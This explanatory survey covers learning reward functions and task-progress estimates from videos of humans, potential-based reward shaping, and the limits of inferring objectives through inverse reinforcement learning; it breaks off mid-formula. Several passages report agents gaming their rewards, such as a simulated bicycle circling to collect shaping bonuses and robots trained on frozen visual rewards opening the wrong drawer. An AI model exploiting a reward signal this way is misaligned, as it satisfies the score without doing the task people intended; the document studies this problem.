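# Learning reward functions and task-progress estimates from videos of humans

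## What it means to learn a reward from video

Methods for learning a reward function from video use recordings of people doing a task to score how well a robot is doing the same task. The input might be a video of someone closing a drawer or pouring water. The output is either a number for each moment that rises as the task nears completion or a judgment of whether the task is finished. The robot then tries its own movements and keeps the ones that raise the score, whether or not they resemble the person's.

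In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. Engineers have traditionally written the reward by hand for each task. For putting a bowl on a plate, the reward might combine the distance between bowl and plate with a check that the gripper is open. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that this effort grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. They count 114 methods that replace hand-written rewards with a reusable evaluator built with the help of a large pretrained model. Human video is one of several sources such evaluators learn from. Learning a reward from video is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which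 infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

### What a film of a person leaves out

A robot that learns by copying needs data that pairs what the camera saw with the command the motors received at that moment. Steering a robot by remote control produces such pairs, but filming a person closing a kitchen drawer records only the images. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes what ordinary footage lacks. It is action-free video, with no record of the motor commands or forces behind the motion, and robot commands generally can't be added afterwards because what people do on film doesn't fit into the set of commands a particular robot accepts. The footage also lacks touch and joint positions, and it doesn't mark which changes the person caused. If a drawer slides shut on film, the hand may have pushed it or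 the cabinet may be standing on a slope.

The filmed person and the robot also differ in body, appearance and dynamics, a difference called the human-robot gap. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines video from cameras that people wear, which is about as close to the hands as footage gets. Even in this video, hands and grippers differ in shape and in the motions they can make, the person's and robot's cameras have different viewpoints, and the images alone do not determine what forces the task needs. Software can reconstruct the hand's path and translate it into robot motion, but hidden fingers, uncertain depth and camera drift introduce errors into the resulting commands.

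Information about objects transfers more easily from humans to robots, because a drawer runs on the same rails whoever pushes it. Wang and colleagues note that such footage reveals action order, changes in the state of objects and the progression of the task, among other things. McCarthy and colleagues imagine robot data supplying low-level skills, such as a grasp, and video supplying the steps of a task the robot has never performed. A reward is a natural way to represent what the video supplies, since it can specify where the drawer should end up without specifying how to get it there.

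This is a hope, and video does not guarantee it. A model that sees only pixels may tie its score to the hand, which is in nearly every frame, and then give meaningless scores when a steel gripper appears instead. McCarthy and colleagues also assume a robot with a body and abilities similar to a human's, and concede that a very different body would work better for some tasks. Such a robot could pass through good intermediate states that never appear in videos of people.

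### One drawer, four quantities

Suppose a five-frame clip shows a person pushing a drawer shut at an even pace. If the task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the drawer is closed, taking longer lowers the total reward.

| Frame | Drawer | Reward for the next step | Value | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | −1 | −4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | a quarter closed | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | no |
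| 3 | half closed | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | three quarters closed | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | no |
| 5 | closed | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The *reward function* scores each state or step by how good it is for the task. Here it gives −1 at every step until the end. The *value function* gives the total future reward expected from a state under a given way of acting. At frame 1, four steps remain, so the value is −4. A *progress estimate* is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how much of the task is complete. A *success classifier* indicates only whether the task is complete.

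Adding 4 to a value in the table and dividing by 4 gives the progress, but only because the person moved steadily and the value assumes the same pace. A robot that needs two steps for each of the person's would have values of −8, −6, −4, −2 and 0 at the same five drawer positions, but its progress at each position would be the same. Researchers use these terms loosely. Liang and colleagues found "reward" used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preferences between two runs and expected returns.

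The most direct use of a learned reward is online reinforcement learning, where the robot acts, the model scores what happened, and training shifts the policy towards higher-scoring behaviour. The model can be a success classifier, but then a robot that never closes the drawer by luck never receives a signal, whereas a progress estimate responds to the first centimetre of movement. In planning, the model scores predicted outcomes before the robot acts. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes this for robots whose policy is already trained. The robot samples several candidate actions, predicts the observations each would lead to, scores the predictions and executes the action with the best score.

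A score can also be used on recorded demonstrations of mixed quality. One can discard the poor ones or, when training a policy to copy them, give more weight to the stretches where progress rises. The last common use is monitoring. SAFE, a failure detector that Liang and colleagues describe, raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold set from successful runs. Another system uses a reward model to decide when to call a human.

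These uses have different requirements. Picking the best of ten finished runs requires only their order. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning requires a score that changes smoothly enough to compare nearby options and takes little enough computation to query many times. Online training is the hardest case, because the robot keeps searching for behaviour that scores well and will find the score's errors.

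### Paying for a step forward

If the reward is the change in progress, the robot receives +0.25 for moving the drawer one frame forward, −0.25 for moving it one frame back, and 0 for leaving it alone. Moving the drawer forward and then back by the same amount therefore gives a total reward of zero.

Rewarding steps towards the goal without penalising steps away from it can teach a robot to go back and forth instead of finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example with a reward of −1 per step and a bonus of +3 for each step in the right direction. On the drawer, a push would earn +2 and a pull −1, so each round trip would earn +1 and the robot would do best by never closing the drawer. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted by Klassen, in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving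 towards a goal and no penalty for driving away from it. The bicycle drove in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and for each move from *s* to *s′* add to the task's own reward the bonus

F(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

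where *a* is the action and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 by which reward loses worth for each step of delay. Add up the bonuses over a run of *T* steps, discounting each back to the start, and the middle terms cancel in pairs:

γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁) + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the one remaining term is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the robot started. It shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

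Klassen's slides give the argument action by action. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. By the Bellman equation, it equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides and rearranging shows that Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) satisfies the same equation with the bonus included in the reward. The bonus therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of actions does not change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds in its abstract that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy.

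With no discounting and progress as the potential, a push on the drawer now earns −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, waiting earns −1 and a pull earns −1.25. Subtracting 1 from all five progress labels gives the closed drawer the required potential of zero without changing these rewards. With the value function as the potential, the rewards are 0, −1 and −2. Each correct step then earns 0 and each mistake immediately earns a negative reward, which is why Klassen suggests choosing a potential that approximates the value function.

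The γ in the formula affects which behavior is rewarded. *Robo-Dopamine (2025)*, which presents a model that scores the change between two states, derives what goes wrong if the reward is the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) while future reward is discounted. The total then depends on how much progress the robot holds over time, which gives it an incentive to reach a high-scoring state fast and stay there. With γ = 0.9, a push from half closed followed by a pull earns 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = +0.025, while waiting earns zero. With γ included in the formula, both earn −0.095. The flaw does no harm in this example because finishing still earns far more than pushing and pulling, but it could do harm in a task where the last step is risky and the position before it already scores well.

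In simulated navigation tasks, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) compared a naive distance bonus with one that used the same distance signal as a potential. None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task, and the resulting policies looped in nearly every episode. An episode that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in naive bonuses, against 2.05 to 2.50 with the potential. As the title suggests, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change how quickly, or whether, a learner finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its initial guess at the values, so a bad potential has the same effect as a bad initial guess.

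Errors in a progress estimate learned from video do less harm when the estimate is used as the potential in potential-based shaping. The best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses this method by adding the discounted change in a frozen model's progress estimate to the environment's reward and setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

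But the bonus has to be added to a task reward, so something other than the video model must detect that the drawer is closed. Without that signal, the task reward is zero everywhere, so all policies are equally good, and a correctly built bonus doesn't change that. A method that trains a robot on the video score alone has to turn the score into a reward in some other way, and the guarantee no longer applies.

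### Saying which task is meant

A single frame has a progress value only relative to a specified task. Frame 1 shows an open drawer, so its progress is 0 if the task is to close the drawer and 1 if the task is to open it.

One way to specify a task is with a goal image, a picture of the finished state. It captures physical details that are hard to put into words, but nothing in it marks incidental details, such as a mug on the cabinet, as irrelevant. A demonstration video also shows the procedure, which matters when the order of steps is part of the task. Zhang and colleagues warn that both kinds of visual goal take effort to collect and can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, body, object appearance and layout, the same differences that make up the human-robot gap. Most progress models now take a sentence instead. "Close the drawer" is easy to write and applies to any kitchen, but it doesn't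 specify which drawer, how firmly to close it, or whether a spoon sticking out should go in first.

### What the usual tests measure

The most common test checks whether a model gives higher scores to later frames in a video of a successful attempt, which requires no labels. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by correlating the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the frame times. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a perfect reversal, and *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) also uses it as the training reward. Kendall's rank correlation is based on how many pairs of frames are scored in the right order. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) notes that a value of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are. If a model swaps the order of two neighbouring frames in the drawer clip, Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8.

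Papers often call this measure value-order correlation. Some compute it on the raw scores instead of their ranks, which also penalises uneven spacing. For the drawer, predictions of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 give a correlation of 1 using ranks and about 0.94 using raw scores.

Success detection is measured by comparing the model's outputs with human labels or a simulator's record. How well a model does on this measure is nearly independent of how well it orders frames. A perfect success classifier outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 on the drawer clip and gets a rank correlation of only 0.71, because it ties the first four frames. A model that ignores the picture and outputs the elapsed time gets a correlation of 1, but it would also report completion at the end of a clip in which the drawer jams halfway.

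Liang and colleagues compared that clock with 27 real evaluators on 1,117 videos of robots at work, labelled for when each condition of the task holds and when it is lost. The clock scored higher than all of them on frame order. The scores from RoboReward, a vision-language model (one trained on images or video together with text) that grades runs from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time on successful runs. The tenth of runs it ranked highest also contained about twice the share of complete successes that a random tenth would. But it detected only about 4 per cent of the moments when the task went backwards. VLAC-Cut was the best of the specialised single-camera models at detecting such setbacks, but it gave success-level scores to half of the failed runs in which the robot moved plausibly without effect or broke a condition of the instruction. RoboReward looks like a sensible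 choice for sorting recordings, but as a step-by-step reward it would let a robot undo its work with almost no penalty.

Frame order also doesn't capture how the robot does the job. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did for picking and placing, but 52 to 62 per cent for tool use. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one of the team's own recordings, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl the robot was told to avoid, and all three models give the run high rewards.

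The remaining test is the success rate of a policy trained on the reward, but this measures the whole system. Zhang and colleagues point out that exploration, the policy's architecture and the way the scene resets between attempts also affect the success rate, so a policy can improve under a reward that tracks progress poorly. An accurate progress model can also be too slow to use at every control step. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from preferences, notes that a model can correlate well state by state and still rank whole behaviours in the wrong order, even though training acts on that ranking.

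The success rate also doesn't show how attempts fail. *CriticHack* (2026) trains simulated robots against frozen visual rewards and checks the outcome using the simulator's own record, which the reward models never see. In one task, the robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, and the paper separately counts failed attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further out instead. Liang and colleagues found that training against a frozen learned reward can raise both task success and wrong-object failures.

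## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a person's objective

A clip shows a person carrying a cup from a table to the kitchen sink, and ends when she sets it down under the tap. She may have wanted to wash the cup, clear the table, or fill the cup and drink. A progress estimate trained on the clip would be the same for all three objectives, because the frames are the same. A robot acting to increase that estimate would put the cup in the sink and stop, which would be enough if she wanted the table clear but not if she wanted a drink.

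A few more seconds of video might show which objective she has. So might watching her in a slightly different kitchen, where two of the objectives would require different actions.

| Objectives to separate | Change to the kitchen | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the cup, or clear the table | The dirty cup starts on the worktop and the table is empty | Carry it to the sink to wash it; leave it if only the table matters |
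| Wash the cup, or get a drink | The cup on the table is already clean | Leave it if she wants clean cups; take it to the tap if she is thirsty |
| Clear the table, or get a drink | A jug of water stands on the table | Carry the cup away to clear the table; stay and pour if she is thirsty |

### Every reward that fits

Inverse reinforcement learning states this problem precisely enough to describe all the objectives that fit. The observer knows the environment (its states, the available actions and where each action leads), watches a policy, and assumes that the policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions under which that assumption holds. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. A reward *R* makes the policy π optimal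 exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, and P_π holds those under the actions the person takes. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state for someone who acts as she does. The inequality therefore means that no other action, in any state, would have led to a next state with a higher expected value.

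In a two-state example, a cup is either on the table or in the sink, and a person can move it or leave it. She moves it to the sink and then leaves it there. If the table has reward *t*, the sink has reward *s*, and the discount factor is γ, then under her policy the sink has value *s*/(1 − γ) and the table has value *t* + γ*s*/(1 − γ). Her policy is optimal exactly when *s* ≥ *t*. Rewards of 0 for the table and 1 for the sink fit, as do 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −4. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns reward.

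Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward in every state, does not change what an optimal agent does in any environment. No amount of observation can rule out the all-zero reward, but an observer who believes that the person wants something can set it aside. The ambiguity that matters, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the filmed environment but different behaviour in another, as the three objectives for the cup do.

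To choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed preferring the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This rule always returns an answer, but it reflects a preference among explanations and gives no evidence against the rewards it rejects.

### Reading a goal from an efficient path

People guess each other's goals all day without much trouble. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model this as planning run backwards. The observer assumes that people plan approximately rationally, given what they believe, works out what someone with each possible goal would do, and applies Bayes' rule:

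P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the person with the cup walks past a free worktop right beside the table to reach the sink. Someone who only wanted to clear the table would have used the worktop, say, nine times in ten, while someone who wanted to wash up or drink would have walked on nine times in ten because they needed the sink. If the three goals started out equally likely, the probability of clearing the table drops to about 5 per cent and the other two rise to about 47 per cent each. The clip doesn't help separate washing from drinking, but if people in this kitchen usually take cups to the sink to wash them, the prior P(goal) will favour washing.

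An inferred goal can predict behaviour in scenes nobody has filmed. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) used a simple animated world to infer an agent's goal and predict how it would act once its surroundings changed.

Infants may consider a person's constraints when inferring her objective. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69 per cent of the infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, compared with 21 per cent if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers' interpretation was that infants assumed she had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but used it only because her hands were occupied when she was holding the blanket.

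Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, suspected that the blanket had simply distracted the infants. According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, when infants first had five minutes to get used to the blanket, about 70 per cent copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were full. A later experiment added a box that made a sound when the adult sat on it, and again found more copying when she had freely chosen the odd method. The question is therefore still open for infants, but less so for older children. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite evidence that five-year-olds work out what people believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort.

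### The same behaviour with the opposite objective

All of this assumes that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's skill, haste and biases all belong to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer knows the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, which is more than any video could show.

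That still doesn't determine what she wants. She may be a rational planner who wants the cup in the sink, or an anti-rational planner who wants it kept out but picks the worst available action at every step. She may also want nothing and carry cups to sinks out of habit. If (*p*, *R*) reproduces her behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that flips the sign of any reward before acting on it. In fact, every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any *R* we can choose the planner that ignores *R* and outputs her policy. Observing her in more environments can't help, because the policy already covers them all.

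When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the policy itself. The habit explanation is about as short as possible because it consists of the policy plus a short instruction to ignore a reward of zero. The anti-rational explanation needs two extra minus signs. An explanation that people would accept needs a longer program because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a buyer would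 have to include the strength of the effect for each product.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but label it a conjecture. Their measure also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language that expresses the right answer in a single symbol. But the sign flip is hard to avoid by changing the language, because any ordinary language can express it briefly.

Even when a person is fully rational, her behaviour can fit opposite objectives if her beliefs are unknown. In an example from an appendix, Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call.

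### Whether modest assumptions about error are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept that ruling out anti-rational planners does no harm, since nobody believes in them. They hope that minimal assumptions about planner and reward, combined with enough data, will determine the rest. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, which they could not do unless they shared such assumptions. But they object to the idea that the assumptions can come from the data.

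The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. This rules out the anti-rational planner. But it also treats mistakes as random, and people repeat the same mistakes. Suppose washing a cup tonight takes 5 units of effort and having it clean tomorrow is worth 8 units. A noisily rational person who doesn't discount for the delay gains 3 units by washing, and skips it with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about one night in 21. The chance of skipping ten nights in a row is below one in ten trillion. An observer who sees someone do this and assumes random error will conclude that the person hardly cares about clean cups.

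Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, dividing anything *n* days away by 1 + *n*. Washing tonight is worth −5 + 8/2 = −1, so she leaves it. Washing tomorrow is worth −5/2 + 8/3, or about +0.17, so she plans to do it then. But when tomorrow comes, washing that night is again worth −1, so she never washes the cup, even though she values a clean one at 8.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman addressed this kind of case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. If the person might discount hyperbolically, ten nights of dirty cups no longer rule out that they value a clean cup at 8. The dirty cups don't establish that value either, because someone who values a clean cup at 3 and has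 no bias would behave the same way. Offering them the chance to make a binding promise tonight to wash up tomorrow would distinguish the two, because the procrastinator would accept and the unbiased person would refuse.

So the reply works when the researcher's list of biases includes the one affecting the person's choices, and the record includes choices where that bias and the person's preferences lead to different acts. Watching more evenings of the same kind does not ensure either condition. Labelling progress as in the previous section's drawer example requires a stronger assumption than Evans and colleagues make, namely that every second of the clip is a step towards the goal.

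### What would narrow the set

If people are close enough to rational, observing them in varied surroundings helps a great deal in working out their objectives. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Its route doesn't reveal whether a square *y* along the way is also rewarding. In a second maze, the agent's route reveals that *y* has some reward. In a third, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11. If it stays wherever it arrives and no other square has a reward, the reward at *y* must be at least γ⁷ times the reward at *x*, where γ is the agent's discount factor. That is 21 per cent if γ = 0.8 and 48 per cent if γ = 0.9, so an observer who is wrong about the agent's patience will also misjudge its preferences.

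An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state in each round, and finds the worst state the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the procedure adjusts the odds to narrow the bounds on the state's reward. Because each environment tests many states at once, it takes only about 21 environments to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within one hundredth of the range between the lowest and highest rewards.

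Such experiments are not possible in a real kitchen. In a more realistic test with simulated 10 × 10 mazes, the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with ten settings of Ng and Russell's selection rule. Even the best combination of maze and setting had an error above 5. They prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible comes close to the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to several tasks, and notes that the ambiguity remains even when the human actively helps the machine, as long as both stay in one environment.

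Internet videos show thousands of kitchens, but usually with a different person in each. Using all these videos to infer one reward function assumes that these people all want the same thing.

The frequencies of a person's actions carry further information if she acts with some randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume entropy regularisation: the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping her choices varied. An action that she takes twice as often as another is then better by λ log 2. The rewards that explain her policy are exactly those of the form

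r(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s′*)]

where E averages over the next state *s′* and *v* can be any function of the state. The last two terms are a potential-based bonus, the same device that lets engineers add a progress score without changing the best policy. A bonus that leaves behaviour alone is also one that nobody can detect by watching behaviour. Setting *v* to zero everywhere leaves λ log π, a reward for doing whatever the person tends to do. It explains her perfectly and has nothing to do with cups.

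A second environment, or a second discount factor, can determine *v* up to a constant, because the same reward must satisfy the formula in both settings. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values of *v*. Cao and colleagues show that this works if the two settings differ enough. The discount factors must also be known.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and co-authors find that whether the remaining ambiguity does damage depends on how the reward is used. Two rewards that produce the same best policy in the original environment may produce different policies once the dynamics change. This is a serious problem for learning from human video, because a robot arm has different dynamics from a human one. If the formula's E[*v*(*s′*)] averages over where human hands move a cup, the term no longer cancels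 when a gripper moves the cup somewhere else.

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers observers who have the wrong model of the person. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong λ in the formula above, which only rescales the reward and changes *v*. But Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard models, even a small error in the discount factor or the environment's dynamics can lead the observer to infer a reward with a different best policy.

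### When the film shows no actions

These theorems assume that the observer sees the person's actions, but action-free video shows only what happened next. Ng and Russell's condition depends on P_π − P_a, the difference between where the person's action leads and where the alternatives would have led. If a flatmate clears every cup into the sink whatever the person does, the difference is zero and every reward satisfies the condition, so the clip rules none out. The observer also can't exclude any reward if they don't know whether there is such a flatmate.

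Video doesn't record force, so we can't use it to test whether a person's reward includes a penalty for effort. A hand resting on a jammed drawer looks much like a hand pulling at it, although the person pulling wants the drawer open and the other may not. People can often infer the goal in such cases, as the toddlers did in Meltzoff's experiment on failed attempts. A model that scores only states doesn't need to infer motor commands, but it still relies on the assumption that the person intended the changes seen in the video.

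One response is to record more than the scene. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, describe 12,500 hours of first-person manipulation with added signals. They treat intent as a hidden variable *z* between observation *o* and action *a*:

p(*a* | *o*) = ∫ p(*a* | *o*, *z*) p(*z* | *o*) d*z*

A policy trained only on pictures and actions learns an average over people's objectives. If half the people who take cups to the sink wash them and half drink, it learns a mixture of the two and cannot distinguish the cases. The dataset adds gaze throughout, muscle activity in 2,500 hours, and brain activity in 500 of those. Gaze reaches an object before the hand does, and forearm muscles tense for an expected weight before the object moves. Wu and colleagues call these signals lossy and do not claim that they identify intent. They propose to test whether the signals improve predictions of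 the action beyond what the pictures allow, and leave the question open. In most of the hours, software estimated gaze from the video itself. Such an estimate may make a cue easier to use, but it can't add information about the person that the pictures lack.

### Tests on first-person video

In the Meta benchmark *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) stop a clip of everyday activity and ask what the camera wearer is trying to do, what she believes and what she will do next. People chose the right goal from three options nearly 90 per cent of the time, and most models exceeded 80 per cent. On beliefs and next actions, with four options each, people were right 70 and 77 per cent of the time, and the models little more than 50 per cent. The wrong answers in these two tests were compatible with the true goal, so a model couldn't find the right one just by recognising the activity. The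 human scores come from only four people, all internal participants.

The researchers discarded questions that either of two language models answered correctly three times out of three without seeing the clip or any description of it. About 6,400 clips yielded 1,700 goal questions after this filter. Much of what looks like reading a goal from video is therefore knowing what people usually want, which is P(goal) in Baker and colleagues' formula. The "true" goals came from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which read descriptions of the whole clip, including what happened after the pause. A person who set out to make tea and got distracted by the dishes could therefore be recorded as having wanted to do the dishes.

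*LIME* (2026) uses first-person footage to learn how to move a camera with a purpose. The footage shows where the wearer turned but not why, so a vision-language model supplies a reason based on the views before and after the movement. This process yielded about 3 million examples. The labels are plausible reasons, but nobody asked the wearers whether they were the actual ones.

Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, set the goals in advance by having 348 people act out scripts while wearing camera glasses. Each of the 3,477 resulting clips has a goal for a digital assistant, such as looking up whether an item can go in the recycling. On clips that raters had found especially clear, people picked the right goal from four similar options 93 per cent of the time, and the best model did so 84 per cent of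 the time.

On the full set, GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, got 88 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. When it had to write the goal itself, its average relevance score was 0.55 out of 1. The list of options helped the model a lot, and a robot watching a stranger's kitchen has no such list. On clips where speech mattered, adding a transcript also improved the models' answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see through a wearer's camera, instructs the model to treat the wearer's words as the main evidence of what she intends, and to use the video only to clarify what the words refer to. To tell washing from drinking, asking the person would be quicker than observing her in a second kitchen.

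### Goals, preferences and welfare

"What the person wants" can refer to their goal, their preferences or their welfare. Suppose a clip shows a man pouring his fourth glass of wine. His goal is a full glass, which the clip shows clearly. His preferences are about which options he would choose over others. He now prefers wine to sleep, but earlier in the evening he may have asked a friend to hide the bottle. His welfare is how well his life goes, and the fourth glass may damage it whatever he prefers. Inferring preferences requires evidence about the options he turned down, while judging welfare requires evidence about consequences and a view of what is good for people. Most methods in this field try to learn only goals, such as filling the glass.

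In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, Ng's co-author in 2000, proposes that machines should have the sole aim of realising human preferences, should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Because people have recorded so much of their behaviour in writing and on film, a machine could learn a good deal about their preferences before interacting with anyone. The proposal goes beyond large-scale inverse reinforcement learning because uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask people what they want. For example, a robot that assigns equal probability to a person wanting to wash a cup and wanting to drink from it has a reason to ask before emptying it.

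A machine that is uncertain about a person's reward function still needs an assumption about that person's rationality. If it gives equal weight to (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*), the expected reward of every action is ½*R* − ½*R* = 0, and it has no reason to prefer asking to emptying the cup. More footage doesn't change these weights. Russell's proposal therefore needs a prior belief that people tend to act in their own favour, along with some account of when they don't. Russell accepts that machines will have to understand human limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about economists who infer preferences directly from choices, noting that someone who misses a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

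Preferences are also hard to infer from records of ordinary life. The woman with the blanket used her forehead because her hands were full, and a film that cropped out the blanket would suggest that she liked touching things with her head. Much of what people do in kitchens is habit, which may have suited them years ago and continues without any current preference for it. A waiter carries cups to a sink because an employer pays him, so the film shows what the restaurant wants and, at most, that he prefers having the job to not having it. Behaviour can also result from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products.

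The hardest thing to recover from video is what alternatives the person had. This is a separate problem from who gets filmed. A preference is for one option over another, but the camera records only the option taken. If the dishwasher is broken, we learn little from watching someone wash a cup by hand about whether they like doing so, and the broken dishwasher may be just out of frame.

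## Rewards from a few demonstration videos, from 2016

In early work on learning rewards from human video, researchers staged the clips themselves, which removed most of the doubt about what the filmed person wanted. Someone opened a door or poured a drink correctly and then stopped, so the last frame could represent the goal. The remaining problem was to turn about a dozen short clips into a reward score that a robot could learn to increase.

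The usual alternative was to measure success with a sensor. A sensor hidden in a door handle can detect whether the door has opened, but measuring how much liquid has reached a glass takes equipment that changes the scene. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, used only a camera and Inception, an existing neural network trained to name the objects in photographs. For each video frame, the network computes about 1.45 million numbers, called features, some of which respond to simple patterns such as edges and others to whole objects. Without changing the network, the researchers looked for features that differed between, say, a closed door and an open one.

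### Splitting a clip into stages

The method first cuts each clip into stages so that frames in the same stage have similar features. For two stages, it tries every possible cut, measures how much the features vary within each part, and keeps the cut with the lowest average variation. Someone has to choose the number of stages in advance.

To check the cuts, the researchers marked the stages by hand and measured the overlap, which is the number of frames in both versions of a stage divided by the number in at least one. With two stages, the overlap averaged 92 per cent for pouring and 76 per cent for doors, against 66 and 53 per cent for random cuts. With three stages, it was 59 per cent for pouring, barely above the 53 per cent for random cuts. The two-stage cut in pouring usually fell when the glass was about half full. The person does nothing new at that point, so stages found this way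 mark changes in the picture and may not match the steps a person would plan.

The next task is to find features that identify each stage. The method gives feature *i* the score

*z*ᵢ = α|μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻| − (σᵢ⁺ + σᵢ⁻)

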